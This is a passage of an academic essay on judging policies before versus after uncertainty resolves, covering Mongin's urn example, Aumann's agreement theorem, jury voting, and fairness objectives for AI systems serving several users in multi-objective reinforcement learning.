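A defender of plain ex ante Pareto can object that all these restrictions are paternalistic. Two adults who can't persuade each other may settle the matter with a bet, as Alice and Bob did. Betting can also be useful because traders who expect to profit from a disagreement have an extra reason to gather information. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that traders often have too little reason to do so, because prices reveal some of what they learn to everyone else.

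The defender may also deny that beliefs and tastes differ in the way the critics suppose. On one reading of Savage, a person's probabilities are just part of a mathematical description of their choices, so they can't be mistaken any more than a taste for apples can. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent. But they point out that people ask experts for probabilities and criticise one another's odds as unreasonable, which people don't do with tastes.

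The best argument for plain ex ante Pareto is that anyone who overrides a unanimous vote has to decide whose beliefs to use. Mongin makes a related complaint that economists who would judge only by results say little about where the observer's own probabilities should come from. A regulator or an AI system may be a worse forecaster than either party. Averaging the parties' beliefs doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose the weights.

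The argument is no defense of the companies' policy or the bet on the pillow, since both reduce the total in every state. It matters when a policy might do some good. In a variant from Brunnermeier and colleagues, Bob is 90% sure that the pillow contains poison, and destroying a poisonous pillow would be worth \$100 to the public. The bet then raises the expected total under Bob's belief and lowers it under Joe's. Their criterion is inconclusive here, so anyone who wants to stop the bet for the sake of the total has to accept Joe's belief over Bob's.

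The defence also depends on whose money is at stake. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone arguing that people are entitled to bet on their own beliefs, but not that a pension fund is entitled to bet its members' savings that way. Many of an AI system's overseers will, like the fund, be taking risks on other people's behalf.

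## Two draws from an urn

The groups who wanted the bridge disagreed about its effects and its value. But two people can want the same thing, start from the same beliefs and still approve a policy that is bound to fail, if each knows something the other doesn't.

Mongin shows this with an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer who sees neither ball asks them how likely it is that an even number of the balls drawn, zero or two, are white.

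If someone drew white, the number is even only if the other person did too, so they put the chance of an even number at 10%. Someone who drew black puts it at 90%. If both answer 10%, the observer can conclude that both drew white and that the number is therefore certainly even, although both of them thought this unlikely.

### From a question to a vote

Suppose the two people are overseers voting on a policy that gives each of them 2 if the number is odd and takes 1 from each if it is even. If they don't approve it, nothing happens. An overseer who drew white expects (0.9 × 2) − (0.1 × 1) = 1.7 and votes yes. One who drew black expects (0.1 × 2) − (0.9 × 1) = −0.7 and votes no.

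| Balls drawn | Probability | Votes | What the policy would bring each overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both white | 1% | Yes, yes | −1 |
| One of each | 18% | One yes, one no | +2 |
| Both black | 81% | No, no | −1 |

If the policy needs both votes, it is approved only when it is certain to fail. Spurious unanimity doesn't explain this, because the overseers have the same values, started from the same beliefs and are both 90% sure that the number is odd. Both will reject the policy as soon as they tell each other what they know.

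This is consistent with the earlier proof that nobody approves a policy they would reject in every state they think possible, because that proof covers one overseer's beliefs at a time. When both have drawn white, the first overseer thinks it 90% likely that only she did, and the second thinks it 90% likely that only he did. The policy would succeed in either case. But each overseer knows that the other's favourable case is false, and the only state neither can rule out is the one in which both lose. Their unanimity was evidence about the balls, but neither could use it when they voted.

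Mongin concludes that people who judge policies only by their results still have a reason to hold a vote, even if they give unanimity no authority. The vote is useful because the observer can learn from the answers exactly what happened.

### Reading out the votes

Suppose both drew white and the chair reads out the two approvals. Each overseer realises that the other must have drawn white and changes their vote to no. Reading out the new votes changes nothing further, so the observer can now safely follow them.

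A second vote can also lead the panel to adopt a good policy it first rejected. After a split vote, both overseers know that exactly one ball was white, so both will approve if the panel votes again. A panel that rechecks only its unanimous approvals will avoid the loss but never adopt the policy.

Overseers could do this reasoning in their heads and vote only once. Under a unanimity rule, your yes matters only if everyone else says yes, so you can vote as if they had. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, the political economist Timothy Feddersen explains that jurors who ignored what others might know would almost always acquit the guilty under a unanimity rule. But in *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) model jurors who vote strategically, and find that the rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely. The chance of convicting an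 innocent person may also rise with the size of the jury.

The urn example shows how such reasoning can go wrong. If the first overseer votes honestly, the second overseer's vote matters only when she drew white, so he should vote yes if he drew black. The policy then passes 9% of the time and always succeeds when it passes. But if she reasons the same way about him, the policy passes whenever both drew black, which happens 81% of the time, and it always fails when it passes.

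### Aumann's theorem

The overseers changed their minds because each learned something from the other's opinion. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that such learning has to end in agreement if people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event become common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. The same theorem ruled out a shared prior for the robot's owners.

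Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (1998) illustrate this with a playing card in *Agreeing to disagree*. One person has seen that the card is red and gives it a 1/26 chance of being the queen of hearts. Another has seen that it is a heart and gives it a 1/13 chance. They can hold these different beliefs for a while, but the two probabilities can't be common knowledge between them.

The proof is short. Let $C$ be the set of states that their common knowledge leaves open, and divide it according to what the first person might have observed. Since her probability for the event $A$ is common knowledge, it must be the same number, $q_1$, in every part of $C$. The probability of $A$ given $C$ as a whole is an average over the parts, so it is also $q_1$. Dividing $C$ according to the second person's possible observations gives $q_2$ in the same way. Therefore

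$$q_1 = p(A \mid C) = q_2$$

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, where $A$ is true in states 1 and 4. The first person learns whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, and the second learns only whether it is state 4. In state 1, the first puts the probability of $A$ at 1/2, the second puts it at 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But the second can't rule out state 3, in which the first wouldn't know whether the second's figure was 1/3 or 1. If they announce their figures and trust each other, the second learns that the state is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2.

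The theorem also doesn't imply that people who agree have nothing left to learn. The overseers who drew white agreed on 90% before anything had become common knowledge.

### More rounds, or the evidence itself

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied people who share a prior and take turns stating their probabilities. If each person could have made only finitely many different observations, they will agree after a finite number of steps. They may repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds before one of them revises theirs.

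Early agreement can be just as misleading. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a conversation in which two people each say 1/4 twice and then both move to 3/4. They prove that any finite sequence of opinions could come from two rational people, provided that once one claims certainty, the other agrees at once. A panel therefore can't tell from its recorded opinions alone that it has finished learning.

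No amount of voting will help if half the balls in the urn are white. Each overseer thinks odd and even are equally likely, whichever colour they drew, so both expect (0.5 × 2) − (0.5 × 1) = 0.5 from the policy and approve it every time. Their opinions are equal and common knowledge, but neither can infer from them which colour the other drew. A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, makes the same point with two people who each roll a die in private. Both put the chance that the dice match at one in six until one of them says what they rolled.

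Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare, in the sense that almost any small change to the probabilities removes them. If 51% of the balls were white, an overseer who drew white would put the chance of an odd number at 49%, and one who drew black would put it at 51%. Exact figures would then reveal which ball each overseer had drawn. A yes or no still wouldn't, because both overseers would approve regardless of what they drew. And few real overseers could state a probability precisely enough for a colleague to learn much from a two-point difference.

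Here is what each overseer gains on average, over all the possible draws, if everyone votes honestly:

| Procedure | One ball in ten is white | Half the balls are white |
|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous vote | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| A second vote after hearing the first | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Showing each other the balls, then voting | 0.36 | 1.00 |

People's opinions also don't show how much evidence they have. In an example based on Aumann's, two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each watches some tosses in private. The first then puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the second puts it at 1/3. The first may have seen a single head, or three heads in four tosses. The second may have seen a single tail, or three tails in four tosses. If the first saw one toss and the second saw four, the chance of heads given their combined evidence is 43%.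 If the first saw four and the second saw one, it is 57%.

### Complementary ignorance

Mongin and Pivato call the overseers' predicament *complementary ignorance*, meaning that people agree only because each lacks information that another has. In their example, Alice and Bob can bet on a card from a deck with a single Joker and will split any winnings. One bet pays if the card belongs to a suit, and the other pays if it is the Joker. Alice privately learns that the card isn't black, and Bob learns that it isn't red. Each now gives the Joker a 4% chance and prefers the first bet. If they shared what they learned, they would know that the card is the Joker and prefer the second bet.

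This is a problem for the proposal that a group should follow a unanimous vote only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. Alice and Bob agree on them, so the group would have to take the losing bet. The overseers' policy also passes this test, because they agree on the 90%. It passes the no-betting test too, since both overseers would gain if that figure were correct.

Mongin proves that also requiring people to share the same values doesn't help. Suppose everyone considers some event more likely than not, and everyone wants a certain prize. They will all prefer, for the same reasons, winning the prize if the event happens to winning it if the event doesn't. A group that maximises expected utility and follows these unanimous preferences must also consider the event more likely than not. In the urn case, the observer would have to think the number is probably odd, although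 the answers prove that it is even.

Averaging Alice's and Bob's probabilities gives the Joker 4% again. One could instead average the beliefs they held before learning anything and then update on what their answers reveal. That gives the right result, but Mongin and Pivato point out that the answers were enough to identify the card without any averaging.

Geometric averages do better here because they give no probability to anything that either person has ruled out. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) gives the example of a three-horse race in which one person knows that the first horse can't run and another knows that the second can't. The geometric average makes the third horse certain to win. For the urn, geometric averaging works only if the overseers report a probability for each pair of draws, which reveals the balls they drew. If they report only the chance of an even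 number, the geometric average of 10% and 10% is still 10%.

*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) defends unanimity principles against a similar urn case by restricting them to situations where opinions are the only relevant data, for instance because private information is hidden from the observer or is common knowledge. This defence works well if everyone already has the information, but it is weaker if the information is hidden, because Mongin's observer can work out the balls' colours without seeing them.

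Another defence is that such principles apply only to priors. Mongin and Pivato reply that the line between a prior and an updated belief is partly conventional. For example, an overseer's beliefs on the day of the vote come before the policy's results but after everything the overseer has learned so far. They think it matters more whether the observer can infer people's information from their beliefs.

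One restriction that does work in the urn example is to follow a unanimous preference only when it is common knowledge that everyone expects to gain. The overseers no longer approve once their approvals become common knowledge. But Chambers and Hayashi (2014), in *Preference Aggregation With Incomplete Information*, show that a group can combine even this weak principle with statewise dominance only if its members share a prior over the states that their common knowledge leaves open. Overseers with different priors may have to give up one of the two principles.

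### When a vote is hard to read

The observer could infer the balls' colors from the votes only by knowing how each overseer would vote after each draw. Suppose the second overseer wrongly believes that nine balls in ten are white. He will approve if he draws *black*, because he thinks the other ball is probably white. An observer who assumes a shared prior would conclude from two approvals that both balls were white, and would reject a policy that was sure to succeed.

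Aumann cites Harsanyi's view that rational people with the same information should have the same probabilities. He adds that the theorem could count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often keep disagreeing. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because each may suspect the other of systematic errors. If overseers start from different priors, exchanging information won't necessarily lead them to agree.

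Copying also makes votes harder to interpret. Suppose the first overseer drew white and voted yes, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the second copied her. With two approvals, an even number is then only 53% likely instead of certain. The policy is worth +0.42 to each overseer on average, so the observer should go along with the vote after all.

In other settings, copying or corruption makes unanimity less trustworthy. *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts where someone may have gained control of the judges. According to the paper, the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, acquitted defendants whom every judge voted to convict, but accepted convictions when some judges dissented.

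Even honest and independent-minded overseers may rely on the same evidence. In another example from the LessWrong review, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Two people each see one of two tosses, chosen at random, and both see heads. Each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. If they learn that they saw the same toss, they should stay at 90%, but if they saw different tosses, they should move to 99%.

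They can rely on each other's reports only if neither wants to mislead the other. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* notes that complementary ignorance disappears when people can exchange their information and have a common interest in doing so. Suppose instead that both overseers drew white, but the first will also get a private bonus of 3 if the policy goes ahead. If she says that she drew black, the second will be sure that the number is odd and will approve. She then ends up with +2 and he with −1. He can protect himself by asking to see her ball. If he knows about the bonus, he can treat even a refusal as evidence that she drew white, because she would gladly have shown him a black ball.

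## Training one policy for several users

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, share an AI system, agree on every probability and describe their interests honestly. An engineer who wants to train the system to treat them fairly must still decide whether to judge fairness by what each person can expect beforehand or by what each ends up with.

Suppose the engineer is comparing two policies for two users. Policy L gives one user a utility of 10 and the other 0, and each user is equally likely to get the 10. Policy M always gives each user 4. The engineer measures fairness by multiplying the two utilities, as the couple did when they planned their move. If the engineer averages each user's utility before multiplying, L scores 25 (5 × 5) and M scores 16 (4 × 4). If the engineer multiplies the utilities in each outcome and then averages the products, L scores 0, because one user always gets nothing,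 and M still scores 16.

| Fairness score | Average first: L / M | Score first: L / M |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 25 / 16 | 0 / 16 |
| Lower of the two | 5 / 4 | 0 / 4 |
| Sum | 10 / 8 | 10 / 8 |

The order makes no difference to the sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

If M is the fallback, Ana and Ben both vote for L. After the draw, the loser rejects the result. A judge who multiplies their utilities also rejects it, whoever wins, so by statewise dominance that judge should have voted for M. A judge who adds their utilities approves L before the draw and the result after it.

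Caring more about equality doesn't help M if the engineer averages first. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a family of scores that, for two people, has the form

$$\Bigl(\tfrac{x^p + y^p}{2}\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, the worse-off person counts for more, until only that person counts. If we apply it to each person's average result, L beats M by 5 to 4 for every $p$, because both people expect the same amount under each policy. If we apply it to each possible result instead, M wins when $p$ is below about 0.76.

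An engineer who scores first also has to choose the formula carefully. Suppose one policy gives both people 1 or both people 9, with equal chances, and another always gives them 6. Both prefer the second, since they expect only 5 from the first. But the first has the higher average product, 41 against 36. Taking the square root of each product before averaging gives 5 against 6, which matches their preference, and this is Fleurbaey's criterion for a judge who uses products. Averaging logarithms instead can lead the engineer to reject a gamble that both people want, like the judge who averaged total scores for the medicine that gave both boys the same fate. An engineer who averages first can use any of the three formulas, because they then rank policies in the same way.

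### Myerson's result on timing

In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) studied the effect of timing on social choice rules that pick one option from any set of feasible utilities.

Suppose a fair coin decides which task the AI gets. On heads, the AI can only help Ana, who gets 10. On tails, it can divide 10 between Ana and Ben in any proportion. If Ana and Ben apply the product rule after the toss, they split the 10 equally on tails, so Ana expects 7.5 and Ben 2.5. If they apply the same rule before the toss, Ben gets all 10 on tails, and each expects 5.

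A rule is *linear* if waiting and planning always lead to the same expected utilities. Write $S$ and $T$ for the sets of options in the two states, $\lambda$ for the probability of $S$, and $F$ for the rule. Linearity then requires

$$F(\lambda S + (1-\lambda)T) = \lambda F(S) + (1-\lambda)F(T)$$

Myerson proved that a linear rule that never chooses an option when another is better for everyone must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) adds that, for two people, the linear rules are exactly the utilitarian ones with "egalitarian tie-breaking".

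A weaker condition, *concavity*, requires only that each person's expected utility from planning ahead be at least as high as from waiting. The product rule fails this condition because Ana does better by waiting. An egalitarian rule, which gives everyone the same utility at the highest possible level, satisfies it. Under that rule, waiting gives each person 0 on heads and 5 on tails, for an average of 2.5, whereas planning ahead gives each person 5.

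Myerson's second theorem adds the condition that removing options the group wouldn't have chosen doesn't change its choice. Any concave rule that also meets the earlier efficiency condition must then be utilitarian or egalitarian. So if Ana and Ben want a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, such as the product, one of them will sometimes have a reason to delay the vote.

### The two objectives in machine learning

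In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps several rewards separate, for example one for each user. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, set out the two main ways to combine them. Write $\mathbf{G}$ for the list of total rewards from one run and $u$ for the score that combines them. *Scalarised expected returns* (SER) averages first, and *expected scalarised returns* (ESR) scores first:

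$$\text{SER: } \max_\pi\, u\bigl(E_\pi[\mathbf{G}]\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \max_\pi\, E_\pi\bigl[u(\mathbf{G})\bigr]$$

Mertens and colleagues recommend SER when a policy will run enough times for its results to approach the averages, as for a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and cares about its average power use and speed. They recommend ESR when the result of a single run is what matters, as for a patient who will undergo a treatment only once. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) makes the same distinction.

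However, running the system many times makes it fairer only if the same people take part in many of the runs. Suppose the system repeats L every day for Ana and Ben, with a new draw each time. After two days their totals are (20, 0), (10, 10) or (0, 20), and the average product is 50, compared with 64 for M. After three days the average product is 150 for L and 144 for M. L is now ahead even though the engineer scores each outcome before averaging, because the draws have started to even out between Ana and Ben. If the system serves a new pair of people every day, half of them get nothing however long it runs.

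The two objectives need different algorithms. Under SER, the value of an action depends on the average results of the whole policy, so an algorithm can't judge actions one at a time. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) show this in *AETDICE* with three actions that give two users (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9). The best SER policy mixes the two extremes equally, for a score of 25, and the best ESR policy always takes the middle action, for 16. One way to optimise SER is to choose how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Average results are a weighted sum of these frequencies, so if the score is concave, as the sum of logarithms is, standard convex optimisation can find the best frequencies. FairDICE, an earlier method, does this from stored data. Mertens and colleagues instead adapt PPO, a common training algorithm, by applying the score to a running estimate of the average results.

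Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a run into the reward now and the value of everything later, but under ESR a product can't be split like that. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests giving the algorithm the rewards received so far. Kim and colleagues do this and then reward each action by how much it changes the score. If Ana has 10 and Ben has nothing, another 10 for Ana adds nothing to the product, while 10 for Ben raises it from 0 to 100. These changes add up to the final score, so ordinary algorithms work again. Another option is Expected Utility Policy Gradient, which adjusts the policy directly and scores past and future rewards together.

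### Remembering who has gained

Suppose a fair draw gives either Ana or Ben 10 on Monday, and the policy decides who gets 10 on Tuesday. If the policy picks whoever missed out on Monday, both end up with 10 and the product of their totals is 100. If it uses another fair draw instead, the product averages 50. The policy needs a record of Monday's result to pick the person who missed out. An engineer who averages each person's total before multiplying has no use for this record, because both people expect 10 either way.

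In Kim and colleagues' three-action example, a small gain before the choice changes the best ESR action. If the first user already has 2, the products become 11, 24 and 27, so the policy should take the action that favours the second user instead of the middle one.

They also tested this with a simulated taxi that could carry one passenger at a time and had 50 steps to serve two groups in different parts of a grid. They trained one policy for each objective from the same stored data and ran each policy 100 times. The ESR policy consistently served both groups in the same run. The SER policy served only one group per run, sometimes one and sometimes the other. In one situation, the taxi had already served the first group three times by step 25. The ESR policy then switched to the second group, while the SER policy continued with the first. Kim and colleagues also propose objectives between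 the two, whose policies sometimes switch.

Mertens and colleagues' experiment is less convincing. They trained policies to assign three employees to three toxic tasks for 30 days, with scores that fall steeply once an employee's monthly dose passes 400. The ESR policy rotated the employees and kept all their doses near 400. The SER policy protected two of them and often gave the least experienced one the most toxic task. But by the formula, three employees at exactly 400 score 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total, while leaving the least experienced employee on the worst task all month would score about 1.9 under either objective. So the ESR policy wasn't optimal by its own objective, and the contrast may come more from the training algorithms than from the order of operations. The example also shows that scoring first doesn't guarantee fairness, because once somebody is far past the threshold, a higher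 dose barely lowers their score.

An engineer who scores each run must also decide when during the run to check. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to send 40,000 vaccines each to countries A and B. One sends A 20,000 a month for two months and then does the same for B. The other sends both countries 10,000 a month for four months. The totals are equal at the end, but in the first plan B has nothing for two months. If we check every month and multiply the running totals (in thousands), the first plan scores 0, 0, 800 and 1,600, and the second scores 100, 400, 900 and 1,600. The paper's general definition scores each run at any chosen times and then averages over runs, so it measures fairness after the draw.

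Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, point out that running totals of users' gains keep growing, so a learning algorithm has to handle more and more combinations of them. If each user can gain up to 1 per round, a total can reach 1,000 after a thousand rounds. To limit this growth, they shrink the remembered totals each round. If a total keeps 90% of its value each round, it can never exceed 10. In their experiments, an agent learned fair policies over long periods with this method but not with perfect memory.

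How quickly the system forgets past gains is also a moral choice. In one of their examples, Alice uses a system alone for ten rounds before Bob joins, gaining 1 each round. If the system remembers everything, Bob must receive the next ten gains to catch up. If it keeps only 90% of each user's total from one round to the next, he catches up after about five. Forgetting Alice's earlier gains seems reasonable here, since nobody took anything from Bob while he was away, but less reasonable if he was there all along and kept losing.

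### Users who discount the future differently

Pitis's theorem, which came up earlier with the example of work and play, gives another reason for memory. It requires four things:

1. Each user, and the system that serves them, ranks prospects by expected utility.
2. What they prefer now for tomorrow is what they will prefer tomorrow.
3. If all the users are indifferent between two prospects, so is the system.
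4. The method works for any such users, and every user's preferences can affect the result.

Pitis proves that no system can meet all four conditions if its preferences depend only on the current situation and what may follow. The proof uses Harsanyi's theorem, which makes the system's values a weighted sum of the users' values. Suppose one user multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma_1$ for each step of delay and the other multiplies it by $\gamma_2$. The system's factor would have to equal both, which is impossible if they differ. This conflict does not arise if all users discount at the same rate.

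It also disappears if the system keeps multiplying each user's weight by that user's discount factor, as in the example of work and play. Suppose Ana's factor is 0.95 a day and Ben's is 0.99, and they start with equal weights. After 100 days, Ben's weight is about 62 times Ana's. The original plan gives Ana little say by then because, on the first day, she cared little about what would happen 100 days later.

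This theorem also requires the system to have a memory, but it isn't about fairness. With constant discount factors, the system only has to know how much time has passed, not who has gained. The objective is also a weighted sum, so averaging before scoring gives the same answer as scoring before averaging.

Pitis suggests letting the influence of the original weights fade, since people's preferences change and a later generation shouldn't be stuck with its ancestors' choices. In an example where tastes gradually shift towards occasional play, a slow fade scores 3.105 by the first day's standards, compared with a maximum of 3.200. The agent works for two weeks and then starts playing every ten days, in line with its later preferences.

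### Recent methods for combining people's preferences

A Markov decision process is a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) look for one policy in such a model for people with different rewards. They object to adding up rewards because the result depends on the scale used for each person's rewards. Harsanyi's weights raise the same difficulty.

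They propose ranking policies instead. For each person, they estimate the share of all possible policies that are worse than a given policy. They then choose the policy whose lowest share across people is highest. They prove that there is always a policy that each person ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the alternatives.

In the experiment, a system could inspect only one of five warehouses at a time, and different people cared about incidents at different warehouses. The researchers averaged the results over ten random versions of the problem. When each of five people cared about one warehouse, maximising the sum gave a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means perfect equality, and the ranking method gave 0.02. With ten people who cared about random sets of warehouses, the figures were 0.20 and 0.06. Maximising the sum was at a disadvantage because the researchers gave people's penalties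 different scales at random.

All these figures are based on expected returns, so the method measures fairness before the draw. It would never choose M over L, because Ana and Ben both rank L higher. A single run can therefore be unfair even when the Gini index is 0.02, though this matters less if the system serves the same people for long enough.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use both approaches for a language model that writes a statement on behalf of a group. They represent each person by a model given that person's opinion, and they measure the person's utility by how likely that model is to generate the statement.

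Blair and Larson's first method chooses a lottery over statements that maximises the product of expected utilities. The lottery is in the *ex-ante core*, which means that no subgroup could do better with its share of the probability. If M were proposed, Ana could object that her half of the probability would get her 10 half the time, which is worth 5 to her. Neither she nor Ben could improve on L in this way. Blair and Larson checked the property on an artificial tree of 81 possible statements. No subgroup could improve on their lottery, but some could easily improve on the single statement with the highest total utility.

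But many groups need a single statement, and for them Blair and Larson look for the one that is best for the group's least satisfied member. They measure fairness on the final text, not on an average over possible draws. Between L and M, their first method would pick L and this one would pick M.

Blair and Larson tested the search for a single statement on three topics, with three runs each, using Llama 3.1 8B. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. For the least satisfied person, perplexity averaged 2.87 with their best search method, 6.35 when they picked the best of four ordinary drafts, and 9.67 with a version of the Habermas Machine, an earlier system that drafts statements and has a model of each person vote on them. Their search had an advantage in this comparison because it optimised perplexity. In a separate test with 42 people's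 opinions on abortion, this kind of likelihood only weakly predicted how people rated statements. Blair and Larson suggest using the statements to inform discussion rather than as binding decisions.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) asks stakeholders how much different features of a transplant allocation policy matter to them. It rescales each person's weights to a common length and averages them. Because everything is linear, the result is the same whether it is measured before or after the uncertainty resolves. The paper adds that a fairness-aware rule could replace the average. Anyone who made that change would have to choose whether to apply the rule before or after the uncertainty resolves.

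### Agreeing on norms instead

*Pluralistic alignment* is the effort to build AI that serves people with different values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it shouldn't aim to combine everyone's preferences. What people say they prefer may not match what is good for them or what they would find acceptable. Developers often ask people whether an answer meets a particular standard, such as harmlessness, and then treat the replies as overall preferences. Maximising combined preferences is also computationally intractable and gives people a reason to misreport what they want. And a single target for everyone doesn't account for the many different uses people have for AI.

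Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system follow standards that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed on. They imagine many systems with different standards rather than one powerful system that serves humanity's combined preferences. This avoids some conflicts. For example, if Ana and Ben have separate assistants and nothing to share, nobody has to weigh her interests against his.

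When they do have to share something, they need a norm for it, which could be L (drawing lots) or M (always compromising). If Ana and Ben accept whichever norm serves their expected interests, they will agree on L. If they accept a norm only when nobody could reasonably complain about any of its results, they may well choose M, since the loser under L gets nothing and could have had 4. So under the alternative, people still have to choose between judging before and after uncertainty resolves when they decide what counts as an acceptable agreement.

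I still think a norm is a better place to settle this question than a training objective. In most training objectives, the answer depends on where an engineer put the average, which the people affected are unlikely to notice. A norm can make the answer explicit and specify whether past losers should get priority. The answer can also vary with the system's role. Ana and Ben might accept L from a system that hands out concert tickets but insist on M from one that hands out medicine.
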